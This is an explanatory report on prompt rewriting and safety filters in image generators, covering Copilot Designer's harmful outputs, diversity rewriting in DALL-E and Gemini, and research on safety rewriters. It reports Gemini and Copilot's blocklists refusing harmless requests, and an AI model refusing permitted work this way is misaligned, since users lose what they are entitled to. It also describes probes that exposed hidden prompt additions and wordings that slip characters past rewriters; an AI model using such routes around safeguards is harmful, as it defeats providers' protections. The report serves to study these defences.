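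The reports don't show whether a rewriter helped or hindered the users. They don't establish whether the groups used Designer's website, which may have had no rewriter, or Copilot, and they don't compare the users' prompts with the text that DALL-E 3 received. Any rewriter in Copilot might have removed a celebrity's name, left the prompt unchanged, or made an indirect description more vivid.

### What Shane Jones reported

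Jones was a software engineering lead who did not work on the image generator and tested it in his spare time. He says he found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards and told his managers on 1 December 2023. They had him file a report with Microsoft's internal security team, which closed the case the same day because it didn't involve a threat to the company's network or user accounts. The team suggested he contact OpenAI through its website. Jones did so on 9 December and received no reply, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*.

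On 14 December, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn that urged OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the letter. Jones did so, and he writes that the department never gave him the explanation he was promised. On 30 January, a few days after the Swift images spread, he described these events in a letter to two US senators, a member of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. He called the images an example of the abuse he had worried about.

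Microsoft said that Jones's method did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products, and OpenAI said the same of its own safety systems. The method isn't public, so outsiders can't test these claims. The disagreement could be partly about what counts as a bypass. Jones wrote that he had got around "some of the guardrails", and a method can defeat one check while another still blocks the image. But he also wrote that the method let him create disturbing, violent images, which contradicts the companies' statements unless they thought their policies allowed those images.

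Jones also argued in his LinkedIn letter that filters around a dangerous model are not enough, and that OpenAI should start by removing harmful pictures from the training data. OpenAI replied that it had removed the most explicit ones. But it had relaxed its broader filters on sexual and violent training images for DALL-E 3, so Jones had a point about how much the product relied on later checks.

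#### Harmful pictures from ordinary prompts

Jones continued his tests and raised a different problem, that Copilot Designer added harmful content to ordinary requests. His letter of 6 March to a committee of Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), refers to an archive of more than 200 worrying pictures. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, on the same day. The prompt "car accident" alone had produced a picture of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car, and several of women in lingerie on or near cars.

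Other prompts produced images of teenagers with realistic assault rifles, and of underage drinking and drug use. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* lists a demon about to eat an infant and Darth Vader beside mutilated children. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* adds Disney-branded handguns and vape pens, and Elsa from the film *Frozen* in the wreckage of Gaza. CNBC, which first reported on the March letters, generated similar pictures with Copilot.

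The car accident pictures are in one respect more troubling than a successful trick, because the user had done nothing to cause them and the prompt contained nothing suspicious for an input filter to catch. OpenAI had found the same fault in an early version of DALL-E 3 and responded by steering the generator away from sexual content on a second attempt. Jones quoted OpenAI's description of the fault as proof that both companies knew about it before launch. But that description concerns the early version, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had left the problem unsolved. Jones's own pictures are better evidence that Microsoft's product still had the fault.

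Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). This fits McDuffie's experience but has the same weakness as evidence about rewriting, since Jones did not say which of ChatGPT's safeguards made the difference.

Jones also doesn't say in his letters how many pictures he generated in total. Two hundred bad pictures out of a million would be a much smaller problem than two hundred out of a thousand, but still a serious one for a product that Microsoft advertised for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." He credited Copilot Designer with doing "a pretty good job" of detecting pictures with blood or widespread gun violence, so the output filter seems to have worked for some categories and missed others, such as teenagers with rifles.

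#### Reports that nobody owned

McDuffie and Jones both had trouble finding anyone at Microsoft who would take responsibility for their reports. McDuffie submitted his to a programme that offered up to $15,000 for finding flaws in Bing's AI features. Microsoft rejected the report because it did not meet the requirements for a security vulnerability, and also rejected a reworded version. Fowler submitted the prompt himself and got the same answer. He also sent it through the form for reporting problematic Image Creator content and had heard nothing a week later.

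Reporting as an employee worked little better for Jones. He writes that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five people, and that he received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office did not pass reports about the product to the product's team. Microsoft said it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that he use them. Jones responded by quoting the message that had closed his case, which makes his account of that report more convincing than Microsoft's.

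The security teams' answers make sense given their job, which is to look for intruders and stolen data. A prompt that produces a forbidden picture involves neither. But Microsoft apparently had no other team clearly responsible for such reports. The known fixes came after press attention. Microsoft conceded to Fowler that "there is more we could have done" in McDuffie's case.

On 13 February, Microsoft said in *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers* that each product had a way for users to report problems and that it aimed to deal with them promptly. A day later, in an internal post that received more than 70,000 views, Jones called for Copilot Designer to be removed temporarily. Microsoft kept the product online. According to Jones's letter to the FTC, the company also did not follow his more modest suggestions to add a warning and change the Android app's rating from "E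 for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further.

### The terms Microsoft blocked in March

Within days of the letters, CNBC found that Copilot Designer had begun to reject several of the prompts. The Decoder and Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* summarise what CNBC could and could not still produce:

| Prompt or subject | After the change |
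|---|---|
| "pro choice", "pro life" | Blocked |
| "four twenty", slang for cannabis | Blocked |
| Teenagers or children with assault rifles | Refused |
| "car accident" | Still worked, sometimes with bodies with "mutated faces" |
| Disney characters | Still worked, including Elsa in front of wrecked buildings |

The list of blocked terms caused over-refusals because the terms also had harmless uses. A student making a poster for a school debate on abortion could no longer use "pro choice" or "pro life", the ordinary names of the two sides in the United States, even though the fault lay in the pictures that DALL-E 3 had associated with the words. The list also blocked "four twenty", which can mean a time of day. The new message made the over-refusals worse. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*, the message warned users that further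 violations could lead to automatic suspension, although it also invited them to report mistakes.

The prompt "car accident" continued to produce disturbing pictures. Microsoft could hardly have blocked the phrase, which insurers and driving instructors might need every day, but a better output filter could have caught them. The refusal of requests for pictures of teenagers with rifles is a more promising change if Microsoft based it on the meaning of the request and not on particular words. The news reports don't show whether it did. CNBC ran its checks within days, and Microsoft said that it was still adjusting its filters.

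### What Microsoft has changed since

By November 2026, Microsoft was describing more checks in its transparency note for Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). It explains that several input classifiers examine the prompt, the conversation history and the system prompt before a model answers, and that output classifiers add another layer. Microsoft admits that sexually charged pictures can still evade its filters, and that Copilot may still decline creative requests that contain certain terms. It also recognises that a filter that treated the word "gay" as harmful, for example, could prevent legitimate pictures of gay people.

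Users can report problems through a feedback tool in Copilot, and Microsoft's operations teams review the reports. Microsoft also monitors Designer prompts for abuse.

The image models have changed too. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator* page offered a choice of the company's own MAI-Image-2e, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3. By then, Microsoft had announced in Image Creator that it would retire DALL-E 3 "in the coming weeks".

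Designer now has a documented, optional rewriter. When users press "Enhance prompt", a model writes a more detailed version of their prompt, which they can edit before they generate a picture. This avoids the silent changes that Salvaggio objected to in 2023. But Microsoft also uses what it calls "prompt enrichment in Designer" to keep pictures from over- or under-representing groups of people, and in describing this it does not mention a button or a chance to edit the result.

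## Rewriting prompts to vary the people shown, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI was adding words to prompts to diversify the people in its pictures more than a year before ChatGPT began writing prompts for DALL-E 3. On 18 July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a "new technique" to make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The announcement doesn't give the earlier rate, so the new rate could still have been low. It also doesn't explain how the technique worked.

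Users had a good idea of the answer within hours. If OpenAI was adding words to the end of prompts, an unfinished sentence about a sign would make those words the sign's text. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how a Twitter user, Andy Baio, tried the prompt "a sign that spells" on the same day. DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words like "woman", "Asian" and "Africa". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports a similar test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a text sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, said that generated images rarely contained coherent text that wasn't in the prompt, which makes coincidence unlikely.

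An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the inference to New Scientist, saying that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

Critics mainly complained that OpenAI had left the image model unchanged. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* quotes the AI ethics researcher Casey Fiesler, who called the method "a band-aid" but accepted that it made the results less biased. Offert and Phan wrote more harshly that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. They have a point, because the model's biases return whenever the system adds nothing to the prompt. But someone who types "firefighter" and gets varied pictures has a better result than before, and it matters little to them which part of the system produced it.

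### Grounding in DALL-E 3

With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT could work a person's attributes into a full description instead of attaching a word at the end. The people in pictures from OpenAI's alpha trial were mostly white, young and female, and OpenAI addressed this by "grounding" vague prompts, which meant adding specific details to them. In one of OpenAI's examples, "a cat dancing to music" becomes "an orange cat dancing to calypso music". In another, ChatGPT turned "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several different scenes, and OpenAI tuned the instructions so that the veterinarians varied too.

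This came from a rule in the leaked instructions. The October 2023 version that Willison reproduced required ChatGPT to state every person's descent and gender directly. Its choices were supposed to be "grounded in reality", and the people in a given occupation could not all have the same gender or race. OpenAI made exceptions for memes, the origins of fictional characters and people who were not visible. The rule had no explicit exception for historical groups, though ChatGPT was also supposed to keep the intent of the original prompt, which could be interpreted as covering them.

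By December, according to the copy that Conitzer and Leben quote, the rule also required ChatGPT to use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". Its six examples included no East Asian descent but listed both "Caucasian" and "White", so if ChatGPT had picked evenly from them, a third of the people would have been white. Equal probability is also hard to reconcile with choices "grounded in reality", because few occupations employ equal numbers of people from every part of the world.

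More than one target is defensible, as Conitzer and Leben illustrate with American doctors. Black people make up about 14% of the US population but 6% of its doctors. If an image generator gave five racial groups equal shares, 20% of its doctors would be Black. Matching the population would give 14%, and matching the profession 6%. With no correction, the share might be lower than 6%, depending on the training images. Conitzer and Leben consider matching the population and matching the profession the best candidates, though they think one could argue for going further to compensate for past unfairness. OpenAI used the world's population as its standard in 2022 and equal shares in late 2023, but ChatGPT users could learn about the second standard only from a leak.

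### The second rewriter that OpenAI left out

OpenAI tested how well different arrangements of language models grounded prompts. It compared ChatGPT's original system prompt with a version tuned for this purpose, and tried each with and without a second model that revised the prompt ChatGPT had written:

| System prompt | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second model |
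|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0. The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The company warns that they are meaningful only in relation to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of real requests correctly. The tests assessed the text of the prompts, and an image generator may not produce varied pictures from a varied prompt.

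Still, tuning the instructions added 3.2 points, while a second model added at least ten. Even with the untuned instructions, a second model did better than the version OpenAI released. The best score came from GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, after OpenAI had trained it for this one job. But OpenAI left out the second model for speed and user experience.

A second model might also have helped with the prompt about bank employees holding signs, which could escape the diversity rule because of the chat context. A model given only the finished prompt would not have been affected by that context. OpenAI doesn't report trying this.

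### Potato kings and a different park

The opposite error was to ground prompts that didn't need it. In OpenAI's example, a scene with tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes, the rewriter added "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles, standing among the potato citizens. OpenAI had trouble with this especially in early versions, which may be why the leaked rule limited adjustments to human descriptions.

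Even an appropriate addition could change more than the person it described. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one included the word "Japanese". The word changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. A user who wanted a particular kind of park would have had no reason to suspect that a word about the man had changed the scenery.

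Attributes could also spread from one person to another. In a prompt for a violinist and a guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist Asian too, although describing the guitarist as African had no such effect. This is a good reason to specify the descent of everyone in the picture, as the leaked rule required, but doing so makes the prompt longer and moves it further from what the user wrote.

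OpenAI soon removed the rule. In January 2024, after it was gone, Conitzer asked ChatGPT for "a bunch of basketball players hanging out" and "a bunch of scientists hanging out". Conitzer and Leben say the effects on the pictures were obvious. Two pictures can't show how large the change was, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why it removed the rule.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google had a much more public failure a few weeks later. In early February 2024, it gave its chat assistant Gemini the ability to make pictures, including of people. Users soon posted strange results on X. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) describes multiracial Nazis and medieval British kings of historically unlikely origin. One user had asked for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943. Other users found that Gemini seemed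 to refuse to draw white people at all.

Many conservatives took this as evidence that Google was biased against white people. Ars Technica attributes a different objection to The Verge, that pictures like these erase the history of racial and sexual discrimination. A viewer who sees a racially diverse German army of 1943, for example, doesn't learn whom the Nazis excluded and murdered.

Google paused Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and a request for football players shouldn't always produce one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious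 than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it mistook for sensitive ones. Raghavan confirmed that a model called Imagen 2 generated the pictures.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, similarly said that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’*, 2024). In a memo, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. Albergotti published the memo in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024).

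#### Was Gemini rewriting the prompts?

None of these statements mentions prompt rewriting. The idea that Gemini added demographic terms to prompts came from users and journalists. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the AI specialist Peter Gostev had two weeks earlier posted a way to see Gemini's modified prompts, and noticed that they contained such terms. Ars Technica gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples and mentions a person on X who claimed to have got Gemini to describe the process. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* described a set of instructions in Gemini as the likely cause but noted that Google had not confirmed it.

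Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treats the rewriting as fact. It also advertises a podcast interview in which Hassabis would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". This suggests that Gemini did rewrite prompts, but the wording is Platformer's.

The users were probably right. Gemini and Imagen 2 were separate models, so Gemini had to send Imagen some text, and the reported additions resemble those OpenAI had already confirmed for DALL-E 2. But the evidence is weaker than for ChatGPT's leaked instructions, which matched Willison's browser traffic. Google's word "tuning" could mean written instructions, additional training, or both.

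Rewriting is also a poor explanation for the refusals, though Platformer attributes them to it as well. A rewriter that adds ethnicities should produce an unexpected picture, but it shouldn't stop Gemini from drawing "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a prompt that ought to work. Raghavan's account, in which an overcautious model misjudged the request, fits the refusals better.

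#### Why the rule needed exceptions

An experiment on DALL-E 3 supports Google's explanation that a general push for variety makes pictures of history less accurate. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 entries about groups of people who took part in historical events, and recorded the races or genders present according to Wikipedia articles. They asked DALL-E 3 to draw each group with and without a phrase asking for diversity. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers counted how many of the seven each picture had correctly included or left out.

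DALL-E 3 got 64.9% of the categories right when the prompt did not mention diversity. Adding a phrase asking for diverse racial groups, which a prompt rewriter can add, reduced this to 56.6%. The researchers then had a language model look up the event in Wikipedia and add what it found to that prompt, which raised accuracy to 68.6%.

The 64.9% may include changes that the researchers did not make, because OpenAI's API already had GPT-4 rewrite prompts for DALL-E 3. Their results for gender look less reliable, because the paper reports identical scores for DALL-E 3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion on all four measures for one of the diversity phrases.

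A simple exception would have prevented some of Gemini's mistakes. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a research system in which GPT-4 checks a prompt before Stable Diffusion receives it. The system adds a random race only if the prompt doesn't already mention a country, nationality, race or ethnicity. It wouldn't add a race to a request for a German soldier, but it would add one to a request for "the founding fathers", which doesn't name the country. Avoiding that mistake requires knowledge of who the founding fathers were.

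Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. The delay in restoring the feature supports his view. On 26 February, Hassabis hoped to restore it within weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024), but it took until late August. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying customers. Google still excluded children and photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

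### Whether to correct the default, and whether to hide it

The best argument for correcting prompts is that an image generator has to give every person it draws a race and gender. If the user doesn't specify them and the prompt isn't corrected, the choice depends on which pictures were common in the training data. That choice isn't neutral, and it often isn't realistic either. Platformer adds that when an assistant doesn't know who is asking, it is more likely to satisfy the user if it offers several kinds of people.

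This argument applies only to vague prompts. It does not justify changing a request for a British king or a potato, where the user has already made the choice, if only by implication. Most of the embarrassing cases occurred because a rewriter changed such requests anyway.

Some critics object to the correction itself. Salvaggio asks what anyone gains by replacing a stereotype of a doctor as a white man in a lab coat with a stereotype of a Black woman in a lab coat. Conitzer and Leben mention the view that companies should leave the bias visible so that everyone can see what the training data contain. This might suit researchers, but it serves ordinary users poorly, such as a teacher who needs a picture of a scientist for a classroom wall.

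The objection to keeping the rewriting secret is stronger. Secrecy may help protect a rule about politicians' names, but hardly anyone needs to evade a rule about varying the people in a picture, because a user who wants a white man is allowed to ask for one. Secrecy therefore does little for the company here, and it hides the information users need to correct a mistake. If Google had shown the rewritten prompt next to each picture, there would still have been bad pictures, but the explanation would have been less sinister, and the person who asked for a German soldier could have seen the added words and asked Gemini to leave them out.

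*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes that whoever runs the system should openly declare a target distribution of skin tones or genders, after which the software writes a prompt for each group. In a demonstration with an even gender split as the target, pictures of librarians and social workers changed from mostly women to a mix of genders. People can dispute a declared target more easily than one they have to infer from pictures of signs.

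Prompts are an unreliable way to reach a target, though, and can replace one skewed result with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested five image generators with prompts meant to reduce bias. With these prompts, DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers, and Grok-2 Image, from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew few or no white people in several occupations.

### OpenAI's comparison of March 2025

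In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with 4o image generation, which is part of the chat model itself. It tested both systems on vague prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". These are some of OpenAI's results for prompts about individuals:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| People classed as Black | 0% | 19% |
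| People classed as male | 86% | 79% |
| People classed as having light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |

The new system was more varied on every measure, but it still drew mostly white men. It also made fewer of the historical mistakes that had embarrassed Google, at least on prompts that OpenAI chose itself. When OpenAI tested prompts with a predictable answer, such as "The founding fathers", the people had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

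The 90% is not a reliable measure of what demographic rewriting had achieved. ChatGPT was still writing the prompts for DALL-E 3 in this test, but the rule on descent and gender had been missing from its leaked instructions since early 2024, and OpenAI doesn't say which instructions it used. The figures also depend heavily on the prompts. The people in OpenAI's 2023 trial were mostly female, whereas 86% of the individuals DALL-E 3 drew in the 2025 test were male. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* found that DALL-E 3 drew mostly Asian people for its set of occupations.

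OpenAI wrote that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance of race or gender. It planned to make the results more varied through post-training (further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main dataset) and to include more diverse examples. It wanted vague prompts to eventually produce people who suited the user's location.

Training the model itself to vary the people it draws addresses the complaint that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model, but it may make the secrecy that people also complained about worse. A DALL-E 3 user could open the prompt and find "Filipino" or "Japanese" in it, but a preference learned in training leaves no comparable text to read. An outsider can only generate many pictures and count who appears in them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, published in February 2026, took this approach with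 OpenAI's later GPT Image 1.5 and a Google model, using prompts as vague as "a person" and "someone". It reports that OpenAI's model drew mostly men and Google's drew overwhelmingly women.

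## Experiments on what rewriting protects and what it costs, 2024 to 2026

Since OpenAI's 2023 tests of DALL-E 3, which did not isolate the effect of rewriting, outside researchers have tested it separately. Some measured its drawbacks for people who want a harmless picture, and others measured how much unwanted content it prevents.

### Copying a picture through a rewriter

The best evidence on the drawbacks of rewriting comes from an experiment that Jahani and colleagues ran at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 2023. They gave each participant one of 15 target pictures and asked for at least ten attempts to reproduce it within 25 minutes. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the most successful fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave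 prompts alone. The version of the paper published in 2026 analyses 1,893 people, while an earlier version, *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, reports 1,891.

The researchers scored the attempts using CLIP, an image encoder that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the attempt's list and the target's, and a perfect copy would score 1. Because the same prompt produces different pictures each time, they generated ten for every prompt and averaged the scores.

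People who had DALL-E 3 without the usual rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people who had DALL-E 2, a modest advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Rewriting reduced this advantage to 0.0069, a drop of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). A summary by The Decoder wrongly reported this as a fall of almost 58% in image quality.

The researchers also ran the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, with little rewriting. Scores rose by 0.0084, about half of DALL-E 3's full advantage. The other half came from people adapting to the better model, for which they wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The usual rewriting lowered scores by slightly more than this second half, so participants would have done about as well with prompts written for the older model if GPT-4 had not rewritten them.

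The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or subtly changed the meaning. The model had never seen the target picture, so anything it added was a guess. This fits the complaints of developers who had specified their pictures carefully and got something else.

The true loss from rewriting may be larger, because the experiment compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting. Jahani and colleagues report that GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts that came with the hidden instruction. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the average similarity between original and rewritten prompts was 77 with the instruction and 44 without it.

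The result also depends on the task. In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,857 people who had to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. This time rewriting improved the results by an estimated 3.2%, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −5.6% to 12.1%). The logos were scored by a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, in nearly 21 million pairwise comparisons. The researchers had also tried human judges, but these disagreed so much that their scores were unstable, so the second result mostly reflects one model's ratings.

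Still, the difference makes sense, because a logo brief leaves most of the design open and extra rewriting steps do no harm, while someone copying a photograph has already decided everything. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image generation system, concludes that a rewriter should leave a prompt essentially unchanged if it is already clear and free of conflicts.

### Why a character appears without its name

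Safety rules sometimes require changes even to a clear prompt. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested whether such changes keep copyrighted characters out of images, using 50 characters including Batman, Pikachu and Elsa. They gave GPT-4 a leaked copy of the DALL-E instructions and had it rewrite prompts that consisted of a character's name. They then sent the rewritten prompts to Playground v2.5, an open image generator, because they could control it more fully than DALL-E 3.

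A version of GPT-4 with vision classified each picture as showing the character or not. A second score, between 0 and 1, estimated whether the picture still had the character's general traits. For Mickey Mouse, this meant checking for a cartoon mouse.

When prompted with only the characters' names, the generator produced about 30 of the 50 recognisably. Rewriting the prompts reduced this to about 14. This is a large effect for a change of wording, but the generator still produced more than a quarter of the characters the rewriter was supposed to avoid.

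The rewritten prompt for Mario shows one reason. GPT-4 removed his name but described a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. This still describes Mario, and it breaks OpenAI's leaked rule that a character's visible features had to change.

He and colleagues found that much less detail can be enough, with "videogame, plumber" consistently producing Mario. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so if most video game plumbers in its training data are Mario, it learns to associate those words with him, as well as his name. To check this, the researchers counted how often words appeared together with characters' names in LAION, a large public collection of image captions. The words that appeared most often with the names were generally better at producing the characters than words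 a language model had suggested. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character also contained more of these words than those that didn't, an average of 0.67 compared with 0.39.

The details that make a description faithful are often the ones that identify the character, which is a problem for a rewriter that is supposed to stay close to the request. It is also a problem for users, since someone who innocently asks for a plumber in a video game may get a picture that infringes Nintendo's copyright.

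#### Telling the generator what to avoid

The researchers then combined rewriting with negative prompts, which are lists of things that the generator should steer away from while drawing. They tried the character's name as a negative prompt, with and without up to ten words associated with the character:

| Prompt | Negative prompt | Characters recognised, out of 50 | General traits |
|---|---|---|---|
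| Name | None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Name | Name and associated words | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten | None | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | "Copyrighted character" | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | Name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten | Name and associated words | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The combination did much better than either measure alone. A negative prompt is unlikely to work when the main prompt names the same character, but the two no longer conflict once the rewriter has removed the name. The general phrase "copyrighted character" did not help, presumably because few captions describe Mario that way. The full combination also worked on three other open image generators, where 1.7 to 4.7 characters remained. On a video generator, 11.3 remained.

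To use a negative prompt of this kind, the system must identify the character to avoid. That is easy when the user gives the name, and a rewriter that deletes "Mario" from the prompt could add it to the negative prompt. If the user only describes the character, the system must first work out who it is. He and colleagues mostly assume that a deployer could do this, though they sketch two methods.

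The character study defines success differently from Jahani and colleagues, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Its scores for general traits suggest that rewriting left users no worse off, but it counts a plumber who isn't Mario as giving the user what they wanted, and someone who typed "Mario" would probably disagree. The measure is reasonable for a company that has already decided not to draw Mario and wants to offer the next best thing, but it is a poor guide to how satisfied the user is. The automatic judge was right only 82.5% of the time, so the counts are approximate, though a drop from 30 to 4 is far too large to come from its mistakes.

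### Training a rewriter to make prompts safer

ChatGPT's rewriter followed written instructions, but researchers have also trained language models to turn unsafe prompts into safe ones. Wu and colleagues built an early example, POSI, in 2024. It learned from pairs of toxic and cleaned-up prompts, and then from scores for the pictures that its rewrites produced. In use, however, it checks only the prompt, so it can pass one that looks harmless but produces a bad picture, or change one that would have been fine. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a lighter method that either replaces problem words, guided by a classifier, or adds a safe ending to the prompt. That classifier also works on text, so visual synonyms would be a problem for it too.

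IPR, the rewriter from *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, also looks at the picture. The researchers trained it in three steps.

1. They took 3,390 prompts from I2P, a public set meant to provoke sexual, violent and otherwise inappropriate images, and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw each one. GPT-4.1 then looked at each prompt and picture and either wrote a safer prompt or answered "keep".
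2. They trained a small open model that can read text and images to imitate these decisions. This took about 40 minutes.
3. They improved the model with reinforcement learning on 842 prompts. The model tried out rewrites, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely.

The reward for a picture is:

safety of the picture + β × match between the picture and the original prompt

A classifier scores safety, and CLIP scores how well the picture matches the prompt. The number β sets the weight of the CLIP score. If β is too low, the rewriter can score well by replacing every request with a harmless but unrelated one, such as a picture of a meadow. Because CLIP compares the picture with the original prompt and not with an acceptable version of it, the rewriter keeps the forbidden part of the request when β is too high.

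In training, the model receives the reward for the new picture minus the reward for the old one. If it answers "keep", the picture stays the same, so the difference is zero, but the model receives a fixed bonus, α. It therefore learns to rewrite only when the expected gain in reward is more than α.

The researchers tested IPR on 300 I2P prompts in six categories, with up to three rounds of rewriting. Two classifiers decided whether pictures were inappropriate, and a separate model, BLIP, scored how well they matched the original prompts:

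| Rewriter | Inappropriate pictures | Match with original prompt | Prompts that ended in "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | not given | not applicable |
| POSI | 24% | 0.230 | not applicable |
| IPR, small model, one round | 18% | 0.233 | 8% |
| IPR, small model, three rounds | 13% | 0.212 | 15% |
| IPR, larger model, one round | 19% | 0.245 | 37% |
| IPR, larger model, three rounds | 16% | 0.239 | 89% |

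IPR made pictures safer than POSI did, and after a single round its pictures matched the prompts at least as well. With the small model, further rounds made the pictures safer but less faithful to the prompts.

Without any rewriter, the classifiers accepted 51% of the pictures, but the "keep" column shows that the small model kept only 8% of them in the first round. It must have rewritten many prompts that needed no change, which is the fault it was designed to avoid. The larger model was far better at leaving such prompts alone. *SafeText* (2025), a paper on a different defence, notes that I2P includes many safe prompts, so it would be useful to measure directly how often a rewriter changes them.

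One of the two classifiers used to evaluate the results had also produced the safety score used in training. The model could have learned to score well on that classifier without making the pictures much safer, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with another one.

As in the character study, combining defences helped. Safe Latent Diffusion, which suppresses unwanted content during image generation, left 29% of pictures inappropriate at its medium setting. Adding three rounds of IPR reduced this to 8%.

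### How much a safe rewrite has to change

Some loss of fidelity is unavoidable, and Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, prove how much. They compare the pictures a generator would normally produce from a prompt with those it produces after a safety measure. The difference between the two is their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any kind of picture. It runs from 0, for no difference, to 1. If every picture has an unsafety score between 0 and 1, then:

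average unsafety afterwards ≥ average unsafety before − total variation distance

If a prompt produces an unsafe picture 40% of the time and the provider will accept at most 10%, any rewrite that meets that limit must change the results by a distance of at least 0.3.

The short proof uses the fact that moving a given amount of probability can't change the average of a score between 0 and 1 by more than that amount. The result gives only the minimum change a rewriter must make, and a clumsy rewriter can change far more. That minimum is zero for any prompt that already meets the provider's limit, so safety doesn't require the kind of changes made to harmless prompts in the copying experiment.

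SPOT tries to follow this principle without training a rewriter. A language model proposes several new versions of a prompt, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost:

distance from the original prompt + penalty × estimated risk above the limit

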